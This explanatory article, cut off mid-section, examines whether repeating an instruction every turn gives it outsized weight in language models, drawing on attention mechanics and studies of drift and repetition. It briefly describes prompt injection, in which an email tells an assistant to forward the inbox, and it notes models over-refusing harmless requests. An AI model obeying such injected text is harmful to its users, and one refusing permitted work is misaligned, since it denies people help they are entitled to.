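# Does repeating an instruction every turn give it outsized weight in a language model's decisions?

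## What repeating an instruction changes in what a model reads

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers use these models to build chatbots, and also agents that search websites, edit files or place orders. Both take instructions in ordinary language, and whoever writes an instruction has to decide how often to give it.

Suppose the company that runs a shopping agent (its operator) wants it to "prefer the cheapest option". The operator can write the rule once, at the start, or have its software insert the rule again at every turn. A turn is one message from a user or a tool, together with the model's reply. At turn 50, the customer asks for a kettle that will last, and the agent finds a badly reviewed one for $20 and a well reviewed one for $24. The rule's wording and author are the same in both designs. Is the agent more likely to buy the $20 kettle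 after 50 reminders than after none, and if so, is the number of reminders the reason?

### The context and its roles

A model by itself carries no memory from one reply to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request for text as independent and stateless, so the application sends the earlier messages again for each new reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers also send the full history with each request to Claude models by default. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the history for a few minutes, but the model still works from all of it.

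A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next reply. At turn 50, the shopping agent's context holds the operator's rule, 49 earlier exchanges and the customer's latest message. A rule from turn 1 is still there, word for word, unless the conversation has become too long for the model to take in and the software has cut part of it. Repeating a rule that is still in the context adds more copies of it but isn't needed to keep it available.

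Each message in that document has a role, which marks where the message came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lists five roles. OpenAI writes system messages, the application's developer writes developer messages, the end user writes user messages, the model produces assistant messages, and programs such as a web search return tool messages. In Anthropic's scheme, the operator writes the system messages. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions on how the model should behave and usually comes first in the context.

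Roles matter most when instructions conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models of the time often gave an operator's system prompt no more priority than text from strangers. In their example, an email assistant opens a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to the sender. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. They proposed training models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs.

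The ranking lets a model follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones. A car-sales bot should switch to Spanish when a user asks, because that fits the operator's purpose, but it should refuse to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues taught the model to follow requests that fit by splitting a task into pieces, spreading the pieces across the levels, and training the model to respond as if it had received the task whole. When requests conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. OpenAI has since added a level for developers, and its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, followed by developer, user and tool messages. Under that order, a maths tutor whose developer forbids giving away answers should withhold them even when a student begs for one. Models often break the ranking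 in practice, as Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava note in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026).

An instruction's authority is the priority it should have because of who gave it, regardless of where or how often it appears. Position can still legitimately affect which instruction a model should follow. OpenAI gives three grounds for setting aside an instruction that a model is able to carry out: it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, a later message at the same level supersedes it, or it looks like a mistake. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* likewise gives later system messages precedence over earlier ones. So a customer who asks for cheap things at turn 1 and durable things at turn 30 should get durable things. None of OpenAI's three grounds concerns repetition, and on this account a rule stated fifty times has the same authority as a rule stated once.

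Automatic reminders can make it unclear how to apply the rule that later messages override earlier ones. Suppose the shopping software stores the customer's preference from turn 1 and inserts it, as a user message, after everything the customer types. At turn 30 the customer asks for durability, and the software adds "prefer the cheapest option" underneath. Going by order alone, the old preference should override the new request, even though the customer never repeated it.

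### What changes along with the number of copies

Repeating an instruction every turn, rather than giving it once at the start, raises the copy count, which is the number of times the instruction appears in the context. It also changes recency, because the latest copy is now just before the reply, and it spreads the copies through the conversation. Fifty copies in one block in the system prompt would give the same count at turn 50, but the nearest would be about as far from the reply as a single copy there.

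Repeating an instruction can also change its role. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose developers ran into a problem in long sessions. An agent whose system prompt tells it to run the tests after every edit stops doing so as the conversation grows, even though the instruction is still in place. OpenDev therefore inserts a short reminder right before the point where the agent would otherwise go wrong. It sends the reminder in the user role because, in early experiments, user-role reminders produced noticeably higher compliance than system-role ones. Comparing OpenDev with and without reminders means comparing a distant system message with that same message plus a recent user message, so recency and role change along with the number of copies. Laddha and colleagues criticize studies that compare sources of instructions for the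 same reason, because a source fixes an instruction's position, role and label all at once.

Repeating an instruction can also give the model examples of instructions being followed. *Retcon* (2026) presents a technique that rewrites the conversation history to put an instruction before each turn, or before every other turn if only the model is being instructed. Each past turn then serves as an example of an instruction and the text that followed it. Three sample conversations of ten turns each provide three examples in ordinary few-shot prompting but thirty with Retcon, and the current conversation adds more. If a model then follows the instruction closely, it may be because of the examples rather than the repetition itself.

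The hardest effect to remove is what a reader may infer from the repetition itself. People repeat what matters to them, so a model trained on human writing could reasonably treat a repeated rule as important. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *BayesBench* while building a test of how models update their beliefs. One model played a person telling a story to an adviser, and before each of its messages the researchers gave it the next fact to reveal. Its system prompt already contained the whole story, so the fact was a second copy. When the researchers quoted the fact verbatim, the Qwen models treated the repeat as emphasis and delivered it, while the LLaMA models treated it as already covered and skipped ahead. The researchers did not test this with a controlled comparison, but it is a reason to doubt that an extra copy pushes every model in the same direction.

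### Persistent and temporary reminders

A reminder restates an earlier instruction later in the context. A persistent reminder stays in the history, so copies accumulate, while a temporary one disappears after one reply. The table shows the shopping agent's context under each design at turn 3, just before its third reply.

| Order | Persistent reminders | Temporary reminders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt containing the rule | System prompt containing the rule |
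| 2 | Request for a kettle | Request for a kettle |
| 3 | Copy of the rule | (removed) |
| 4 | Reply about the kettle | Reply about the kettle |
| 5 | Request for a toaster | Request for a toaster |
| 6 | Copy of the rule | (removed) |
| 7 | Reply about the toaster | Reply about the toaster |
| 8 | Request for a lamp | Request for a lamp |
| 9 | Copy of the rule | Copy of the rule |
| Copies in the context | 4 | 2 |

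By turn 50, the context contains 51 copies of the instruction with persistent reminders and 2 with temporary ones. The latest copy is in the same position in both designs, so the temporary reminder is as recent as the persistent one.

Anthropic offers both as settings. By default, a system message that a developer inserts partway through a conversation stays there on every later request. The developer can instead make it "turn-scoped", a feature in beta, so that the model stops receiving its text once there is a later user message. A message that only returns tool results counts as a user message, so an agent working through a long series of tool calls needs a new reminder after each batch. Anthropic recommends the setting for such reminders so that they do not accumulate. The old copies remain in the list of messages that the application sends, but the model does not receive them, so an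 engineer reading the application's log at turn 50 could count 50 reminders when the model received one.

Samanta and colleagues got the same effect by hand by appending the steering message, generating one reply and then deleting the message. The replies that the model wrote under the temporary reminder stay in the history, though, so an agent that has bought the cheapest item 49 times still has those purchases in its context as precedents.

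### What would count as outsized weight

An instruction has outsized weight when it influences a decision more than its authority and information justify. Testing for this requires three measurements, which can diverge.

Compliance is how often a model follows an instruction when nothing conflicts with it. Laddha and colleagues measure it as a control by sending each of their instructions alone. Without that control, a model that cannot follow an instruction would look like one that prefers a rival instruction.

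The rule's win rate is how often it prevails over a rival. In one of Laddha and colleagues' trials, the operator's policy, the repository's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different capitalization style for the fields of a data file. A reply can follow at most one of them, and a program checks which. The win rates count only "decided" replies, meaning those that followed one of the competing instructions. Leaving out the other replies can change the rate considerably. When the researchers tagged instructions with explicit priorities, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, obeyed the priorities in 98.51% of decided replies but in only 87.08% of all usable ones, because some replies acted on neither option.

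Repeating a rule can damage a model's other goals. Samanta and colleagues found that the model repeated any concrete phrase in their recurring instruction nearly word for word in every message, which spoiled the natural conversation they wanted. Compliance scores can hide this kind of damage. OpenAI describes the classic case from safety training, in which a model scores well by refusing even harmless requests. Similarly, a maths tutor reminded every turn not to give away the answer might refuse to confirm an answer that the student has already worked out.

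Higher compliance does not by itself show that repetition gives an instruction outsized weight, because the repetition may only be offsetting drift, the decline in a model's adherence to an early instruction as a conversation grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent follows a rule 95% of the time at turn 1 and 70% of the time at turn 40, and that reminders bring turn 40 back up to 95%. The reminders worked, but they only restored the influence the rule had when the operator first gave it. The rule would have outsized weight if the reminded agent bought the $20 kettle for a customer who had asked for durability, when the same agent with the rule fresh at turn 1 would have bought the other kettle.

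Win rates also need careful interpretation, because a higher one doesn't always mean that repetition has given an instruction too much weight. An operator's rule should always beat an order hidden in a web page, so if repeating the rule raises its win rate from 80% to 95%, the repetition is correcting a fault. The hidden order has no authority and should never win, however often it is repeated. Better tests of outsized weight are cases where the rule should lose or give some ground, such as a default that users may override or an instruction to "prefer" a low price, which doesn't rule out everything else.

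### Isolating the number of copies

To measure the effect of earlier copies, an experimenter has to vary their number, say from 0 to 49, while keeping the latest copy's wording, role and position just before the reply the same. Neutral text of equal length replaces any missing copies so that the context does not shrink. The experimenter also supplies the same past replies in every condition. If the model wrote its own, its replies would vary with the number of reminders, and by turn 50 the histories would differ in much more than the number of copies. Developers can supply these replies fairly easily. Anthropic, for example, accepts assistant messages written by the developer.

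The result is fairly easy to interpret when the context also contains a rival instruction of known authority. If the rule's win rate stays flat as earlier copies accumulate, the reminders' effect comes from recency or role, and temporary reminders work just as well. If the win rate climbs, a persistent reminder gains force with each turn, which the operator didn't intend. Some of that climb could still come from the model treating repetition as a sign of importance. An experimenter could check this by adding a line explaining that the software repeats the rule automatically and seeing whether the climb disappears.

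Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, made a similar comparison within a single prompt. Seven models answered 300 medical multiple-choice questions under an instruction to work through eight headings and give no answer before the third. The instruction could appear in the system message, before the question, after it, or in any combination of the three. With one copy after the question, 89.29% of responses passed all eight automatic checks. Keeping that copy and adding a second raised the figure to 94.52% when the second was in the system message and 93.48% when it was just before the question. With all three copies, the figure was 93.24%. Adding one earlier copy therefore raised the pass rate by four or five percentage points, and adding both raised it no further.

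Across all placements, accuracy on the medical questions was 60.21% with either one copy of the instruction or two. The share of responses that committed to an answer too early, which the instruction forbade, rose from 1.52% to 2.30% with the second copy. Repetition therefore improved adherence to the part of the instruction about headings but slightly worsened adherence to another part. The gain was in compliance only, since no condition tested the headings against a competing instruction. Lavrenko also tested single questions, so the results don't show whether repetition keeps a rule from fading over a long conversation.

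## Why repeated or recent text could carry more weight inside a model

Whether a rule from turn 1 has gained or lost influence by turn 50 depends on how the model combines its text with everything around it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. Attention has a fixed total to distribute, so it is an obvious possible explanation, though not the only one, if an old rule fades or a repeated one gains force.

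### How attention works

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's numbers with information from earlier tokens. Units called attention heads do this work, and each layer has many of them. For the token that the model is currently processing, a head takes four steps:

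1. It computes a "query" from the current token's numbers, and a "key" and a "value" from the numbers of every token so far.
2. It compares the query with each key, which gives every token a score. A higher score means a closer match.
3. It converts the scores into shares with a function called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all tokens.
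4. It multiplies each value by its token's share, adds up the results and uses the sum to update the current token.

In symbols, the share of token j among n tokens with scores s is:

share of j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

The shares always add up to 1. If three tokens score 3, 0 and 0, their weights before the division are about 20, 1 and 1, and the first token gets 91% of the attention. If 97 more tokens are added, all scoring 0, the first token's share falls to 17% even though its score hasn't changed, because the attention is now split among 100 tokens.

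### A toy calculation

Suppose the shopping agent's rule is 20 tokens long and each of its tokens weighs 20 times as much as an ordinary token (a score lead of about 3), giving the rule a total weight of 400. Each turn adds 1,000 ordinary tokens, so the rule's share falls from 400/1,400, or 28.6%, at turn 1 to 400/10,400, or 3.8%, at turn 10. The table compares three ways of giving the rule. In the last column, the context holds the original rule and only the latest reminder.

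| Turn | Stated once | Restated every turn, all copies kept | Restated every turn, older reminders removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 28.6% | 7.4% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 28.6% | 1.6% |

Keeping every copy holds the rule's share steady, because the total text of the rule grows in proportion to the conversation. In a conversation with 10,000 ordinary tokens, one copy gets a 3.8% share and ten copies get 28.6%. The reminders therefore offset dilution when turn 10 is compared with turn 1, but they also raise the rule's share more than sevenfold compared with having only one copy at turn 10.

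Repetition can also raise the instruction's share of attention above its starting level. If turn 1 contains 1,000 ordinary tokens and the next nine turns contain only 100 each, ten copies of the instruction together get 68% of the attention. This could happen in an agent that makes many short tool calls, with a reminder after each.

The calculation covers a single attention head and treats all copies alike, regardless of position. In real models, heads differ from one another, and their scores depend on the text's content and position.

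### Attention decay as an explanation for drift

The idea that drift comes from dilution goes back to Li, Liu and colleagues' *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a 2023 model, talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. At each round they swapped in a test question to check whether the model still followed its own prompt, such as "Always reply in French". The model followed its own prompt less as the conversation went on, and gradually took on the other copy's instructions.

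The researchers then tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention dropped sharply between turns but stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply. Plain dilution would have produced a smooth decline with every token, so the toy calculation correctly predicts a decline for this head, but not that it happens in steps. The researchers suggested that the share drops between turns because the other speaker's words bring in new material, while the model's own words stay close to what is already in the context.

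As they acknowledged, this showed only that drift and attention decay occur together, so they built split-softmax, a method that directly raises the system prompt's share of attention. It replaces a share π with π^k, where k lies between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other shares so that the total stays at 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. For the same loss of accuracy on a general-knowledge test, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt did, without adding any copies. That is some evidence that attention matters, but two years later *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still described attention decay as a hypothesis. It also listed the hypotheses that models are poor at suppressing competing text and that training rewards them for saying what seems expected in the conversation.

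### Why attention share is not decision weight

A token can receive a large share of a head's attention and still contribute little to the decision, because its value vector may contain no relevant information. For example, trained models often put a lot of attention on the first token of the context, whatever it is.

Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found that a repeated word's influence can fall even as the attention it receives grows. Wang repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured how likely the model was to produce it again, either straight after the repeated block or in a new sentence that followed. Straight after the block, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. In the new sentence, it rose at first and then fell, averaging 22.3% after three copies and 6.5% after thirty for Qwen2.5-14B. Yet the block's total share of attention kept growing with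 the number of copies in the standard left-to-right models whose attention Wang examined.

Wang reports the decline in all 13 models tested, but that count is based on how far each word fell from its own peak, which can never be negative. The average curve turned down before thirty copies in 12 of the 13 models, which is more persuasive. This means the 28.6% in the toy calculation can't be read as 28.6% of the influence over which kettle the agent buys. It doesn't show that thirty reminders work less well than three, because the repeated words were nouns, not instructions.

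### Four other mechanisms

**Causal masking.** Most language models process text in one direction, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. If the instruction "prefer the cheapest option" comes before a customer's request for a kettle that will last, the model processes the instruction without any information about the request. When it processes a second copy placed after the request, it can take the request into account. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) offers this explanation for why sending a whole prompt twice often improves accuracy, while padding it to the same length with full stops does not. The explanation would also fit Lavrenko's finding that two copies of an instruction beat one and a third added nothing. With one copy before the question and one after, the model can already process the question in light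 of the instruction and the instruction in light of the question, so a third copy offers no new combination.

Models can give extra weight to later text simply because it is later. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, separated this from the effect of the number of examples. They showed two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, a few sentences with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" and asked for the label of a new sentence. Removing one of the two "foo" examples reduced the total attention on "foo" in the attention heads that mattered for that answer, and so did keeping both examples but moving them earlier. Removing the position signal from those heads shifted attention from nearby examples to distant ones. Accuracy then varied 23.4% less with the order of the examples in Llama-7B and 10.6% less in GPT-J, so most of the sensitivity to order had some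 other source.

Moving old text closer to the reply could take advantage of the same preference. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) describes a dialogue system that copies relevant facts from earlier turns into its reasoning before it answers. Attention to any single past turn shrank as dialogues grew longer, but copying a fact into the reasoning focused attention on it again.

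Transformers learn to continue patterns already in the context, which can lead them to copy repeated text. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found attention heads that became fully active only once the context held two identical sequences. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined prompts in which one name appears twice and the right answer is a different name. At the points in training when models did worst on this task, certain heads pushed them towards the repeated name, and replacing those heads' output with an average helped the right answer. Copying would make a model more likely to repeat an instruction's wording, which isn't the same as obeying it. This may be why the chat model repeated phrases from Samanta and colleagues' recurring instruction almost word for word.

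One hypothesis is that training on conversations in which people change their minds teaches a model to follow whatever came last. The model might then treat an automatic reminder as a new decision by the operator. Li and colleagues do attribute drift to training, but their explanation is that models of the time learned from single exchanges and then had to handle long conversations.

These mechanisms make different predictions about persistent and temporary reminders.

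| Mechanism | Do older copies add force? | Would temporary reminders work as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger attention share | Yes, by less each time | No |
| Causal masking | Hardly, once a copy follows the latest request | Almost |
| Position | No | Yes |
| Copying | Yes, mainly for the rule's own wording | No, and old replies still serve as patterns |
| Training on updates | No | Yes |

### How fast a prompt's influence fades

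*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) gives a formal proof of the dilution argument. The name comes from physics, where a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Xiang compared two prompts, which might differ by a single word, and followed both with the same human-written text, so any later difference in the model's internal numbers between the two runs must come from the prompts.

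The proof covers transformers that use softmax attention and normalize the input to each layer, as most current ones do. It requires that attention scores stay within fixed limits, which normalization guarantees, and that the numbers entering the normalization step not get too close to zero. Xiang checked the second condition on the texts used in the measurements but did not prove it in general.

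If scores are limited, a prompt of P tokens in a context of n tokens gets a share of at most P × e^Δ / n, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the toy calculation, Δ is about 3, so the limit at turn 10 is 4.0%, just above the actual share of 3.8%. The limit shrinks towards zero as the context grows.

A prompt also has an indirect route, because later tokens absorb information about it and pass it on. Xiang calls this relay. With relay included, the difference between the two runs after t tokens is at most:

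C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

Here L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the model. Relay adds the logarithm, which slows the fading, but the division by t eventually outweighs it. The theorem is "conditional" because it treats the text written so far as fixed. In practice, that text depends on the prompt. For example, a model that starts in French fills its context with French, which keeps it writing in French. When Xiang let small models write freely, the prompt's language was still recognizable from the text after 512 tokens, but the prompt's details and phrasing were not.

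The formula gives no useful limit for trained models at realistic lengths. In the early layers of a trained Pythia-160m, a small research model, the gap Δ between the highest and lowest scores was typically 17 or more. That makes e^Δ larger than 10 million, so for a 20-token prompt the limit would start to matter only after hundreds of millions of tokens. But in the deeper layers of trained models, Xiang measured the difference shrinking roughly in proportion to t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, so a text ten times as long left between a fifth and just over a quarter of it.

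To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores by an amount that grew with the length of the text. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, this lowered the decay exponent from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's trace lasted much longer. Applying the same boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered the exponent only to 0.53. Dilution therefore causes much of the fading in this model, although cancelling it made the model about 16% worse at predicting ordinary text, measured by perplexity.

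Xiang then tried milder boosts on chat models whose system prompt told them to answer only in French:

- **One long reply.** In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the share of replies entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%.
- **Eight turns with a user who writes in English.** Without a boost, 78% of conversations with the 1.5B model stayed in French throughout, and with the best boost 91% did. Each condition had 32 conversations, so the difference is about four conversations.

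A constant boost of the same average size worked about as well as one that grew with the text, so the amount of extra attention seems to matter more than how it changes over time. When Xiang forced the 1.5B model to keep writing to a fixed length, the boost also raised the share of outputs whose second half talked about the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler after the story had ended, and late replies in the eight-turn conversations showed no such increase. These experiments boosted attention to a single copy of the instruction, so they show that extra attention can improve compliance in small models, but not that repeating an instruction works the same way.

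### When a failed command becomes a pattern to copy

An agent acts by writing commands, known as tool calls, for other software to run. When a call fails, the agent's software normally adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this record made six small models from four families more likely to write the failed call again. Among four candidate actions, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the attempt.

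Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the effect of the call's text from the effect of the reported failure. The text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. In further tests, Gumaan changed how the context recorded the failure. The table shows how much each change shifted the log-probability of repeating the call, relative to the usual record. An increase of one unit multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

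| Change to the context | Effect on repeating the call |
|---|---|
| Error message quotes the call again | +0.71 |
| Same call has failed twice | +3.33 |
| Same call has failed three times | +4.03 |
| Failed call moved earlier | −0.88 |
| System prompt adds an instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07, indistinguishable from zero |
| Description of the failure replaces the call's text | −13.22 |

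An extra copy inside the error message roughly doubled the probability of repeating the call. Moving the failure further back reduced the probability much less than removing the text did, so recency explains little of the effect. The jump after a second failure is harder to interpret, because the context then contains both another copy of the call and an example of an agent responding to failure by trying the same thing again. The model may be copying that behaviour.

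The instruction not to repeat calls carried the operator's authority but barely changed the probabilities. Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks on its own. With the instruction, repeats fell from 31% of failed actions to 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also completed 58% of the tasks instead of 42%, but the experiment didn't identify why. Software that blocked the exact failed call cut repeats to 8%. Deleting the failed attempt from the context raised them to 80%, because a model that always picks the most probable token makes the same choice when given the same context.

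These results concern text that the model wrote and could write again. A reminder such as "prefer the cheapest option" is not an action, so the agent wouldn't buy a kettle by copying it. The agent's record of past purchases is closer to Gumaan's case.

### From small models to large ones

The softmax arithmetic is the same for models of any size, but each model learns the scores that go into it. Suppose a larger model gave each token of the rule 2,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, which takes a score lead of 7.6 instead of 3. A single copy would still have 44% of the attention at turn 50, compared with 0.8% in the original calculation. We can't tell from small models which figure is closer for a large one.

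These trends also can't be reliably extended to larger models. Gumaan's models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the learned numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. Within each family, the larger model was less prone to repeat its failed call because it copied less, not because it made better use of the error message. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. Wang found no steady trend within the Qwen2.5 family, where the decline from repetition was largest at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

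Large models differ from those Xiang tested in more than size. Xiang measured fading in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and no training on dialogue, and notes that such training might change the rate. The proof does not cover models in which each token can draw only on a fixed window of recent text. Leviathan and colleagues observe that models that reason before answering often begin by restating the request, which gives them a recent copy even if the operator does not repeat it. When the researchers asked models to think step by step, sending the prompt twice made little difference.

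Finally, tracing a mechanism requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies with leading closed models don't give to outsiders. Outside researchers can still test whether older copies increase an instruction's influence by counting the copies they send and recording what the model decides, though this may not explain the effect.

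## Experiments that repeat an instruction within one prompt

The simplest way to test the effect of repetition is to send a model the same prompt with one copy of some text and with several, then compare the answers. The model has no conversation over which to drift from an instruction, so any gain must come from something other than reversing drift. However, most of these experiments repeat a question, or a prompt that mixes a question with instructions, and score whether the answer is correct. Only a few repeat an instruction alone and check whether the model follows it.

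### Sending the whole prompt twice

In February and March 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They sent each prompt once on its own and once followed by a full copy of itself. A typical prompt held a science question, four possible answers and an instruction to reply with one letter, so the copy repeated the instruction along with everything else.

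The researchers used seven benchmarks, or sets of test questions. Five were standard ones covering science, general knowledge and maths. The researchers designed the other two, both about finding names in lists, to show where repetition helps. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks in two versions, with the question before or after the answer options, which made ten tests for each of seven models. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold for significance was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, roughly half of them declines.

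The largest gains came on the list tasks. One gave the model 50 names followed by the question "What's the 25th name?" Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. With one copy, the model processes the whole list before it reaches the question, but a second copy lets it process the list again with the question already in its context. Repetition also helped more on multiple-choice tasks when the options came before the question. Both results fit the causal-masking explanation, in which a token can draw only on earlier tokens.

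A third copy made little difference on most tests, but on the two list tasks it often raised accuracy well above the level with two copies.

When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repetition improved accuracy in only five of 28 tests, reduced it in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. Akhmedova found a similar contrast in newer models in *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, a replication for orq.ai, which sells a platform for running language models. Akhmedova made 170 comparisons between repeated and single prompts across 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repetition significantly improved results in 100 comparisons and worsened them in 15. Thirteen of those 15 involved models that reason before answering. On the 50-name task, a second copy of the prompt added 46 percentage points for models that answered directly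 but only about 10 for models that reasoned.

Akhmedova also turned reasoning on and off in GPT-5.4. On the second list task, which asks for the item between two others, the model scored 26% with neither reasoning nor repetition, 47% with reasoning alone, 75% with repetition alone, and 61% with both. Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences would be unreliable, but these are large. They suggest that the benefits of reasoning and repetition partly overlap, and that repetition adds less when the model already reasons.

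The list results have limited relevance to the shopping agent from earlier sections, because "Prefer the cheapest option" is a short rule that the agent doesn't have to find among 50 similar items. A second copy of a whole prompt can help a model locate information without making it more likely to follow instructions.

### Repeating only the question

The idea of repeating a question goes back at least to *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers added "Read the question again:" and a second copy after each question, in 112 experiments on 14 sets of reasoning problems. Most of the models improved on most of the problems, even when they reasoned step by step. For example, ChatGPT's accuracy on school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning rose from 78.77% to 80.59%.

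On the same maths problems, accuracy peaked at two or three copies and then fell. Xu and colleagues suggest that many copies may act as examples that lead the model to write the question again instead of answering it. They also suggest that many copies make the prompt unlike the text the model learned from, where a question rarely appears more than twice. There may be no single best number of copies. When Wang repeated a noun and measured its probability in a new sentence, the average probability was highest after one copy in some models and after thirty copies, the most tested, in another.

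In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) found no reliable benefit from repeating a question. They gave five models one, three or five copies of each question, using 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets. The largest gain was six percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This result need not contradict Leviathan and colleagues' 47 wins, because the two experiments repeated different parts of the prompt. Shaier and colleagues normally put the passage before the question, and they repeated only the question. The model could already draw on the whole passage when it processed the first copy of the question, so more copies in the same place gave it little new information. Leviathan and colleagues also repeated the lists and answer options, so the model could process them again after it had seen the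 question.

But the order of the text can't be the whole explanation. Shaier and colleagues also put the question both before and after the passage, which should have let the model process the passage with the question already in its context. GPT-4o-mini scored 56% on one dataset with this arrangement and 58% with the question only at the end.

The type of task probably matters too. Shaier and colleagues also ran the questions with no passage, so models had to answer from their training. Repeating the question then comes close to repeating the whole prompt. The scores of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, which both studies tested, changed by no more than one percentage point. Repeating a short question does little to help a model recall a fact, but repetition may help a lot when the model has to count through a list.

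Shaier and colleagues could also have missed small gains, because with 500 questions and accuracy near 50%, chance typically moves a score by about two points. Llama 3.1, one of the smaller models they tested, gained between two and six points on all three datasets when it had five copies and no passage. That is weak evidence of a real effect in that model, but the gains are much smaller than the jump to 97.33% on the list of names.

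### Placement and selection

Experiments with images show more clearly how much placement contributes. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images, placing the question before the image, after it, or both. An image takes up hundreds of tokens, so a question before it is far from the reply. On one difficult benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 27.0% of question groups correctly with the question first and 35.1% with it last, although the content was identical.

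The researchers then blocked the answer position from drawing directly on the question. This reduced accuracy by 5.6 percentage points when the question came last but made no significant difference when it came first. The early question affected how the model processed the image, but the model made little direct use of the question when producing the answer.

Putting the question before the image lowered accuracy, and adding a second copy of the question after the image recovered most of the loss. A single copy after the image avoided the loss entirely, so most of the benefit came from the second copy's position rather than from repetition. Repeating both the image and the question beat the best arrangement with one copy of each, by as much as 19 percentage points on another benchmark. As with the lists, the larger gain came from repeating the material the question was about.

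Repeating only part of a prompt may be enough to help a model. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a small component that picks out the 15% of a prompt's tokens the model would find hardest to predict. The method then repeats only those tokens, after the line "Pay attention to these key tokens". The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with each approach.

| Prompt | Average over seven benchmarks | MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
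|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Whole prompt repeated | 68.5% | 60.3% |
| Selected tokens repeated | 68.3% | 63.2% |

Repeating a few tokens produced nearly all of the average gain and avoided the decline that full repetition caused on the general-knowledge test. Randomly chosen tokens helped much less, so the line asking for attention alone can't explain the result. Repeating more of the prompt did not steadily improve accuracy, and Widjaja and colleagues suggest that extra tokens dilute the useful ones. If influence simply grew with the amount of repeated text, full repetition should have clearly beaten partial repetition.

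### Repeating only the instruction

A small side experiment in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) comes closer than these results to showing directly what happens when an operator repeats a rule. Its prompt asked models whether the person who wrote a social media post was depressed and told them to answer only "Yes" or "No". The experiment then added a line at the end that restated the required format. The models that improved most, by more than 10%, were all made by Mistral. Most others improved by 1–2%, while Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. A model could improve by judging the posts better or just by answering in the format the scoring required.

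Lavrenko's experiment with medical questions was much larger. It tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3 235B, on 300 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of three collections. The instruction had eight headings and required the model to work from the facts of the case and what they imply to a provisional answer. The model then had to name the strongest rival answer, say what decided between the two and what would change its answer, and reconsider before giving a final answer.

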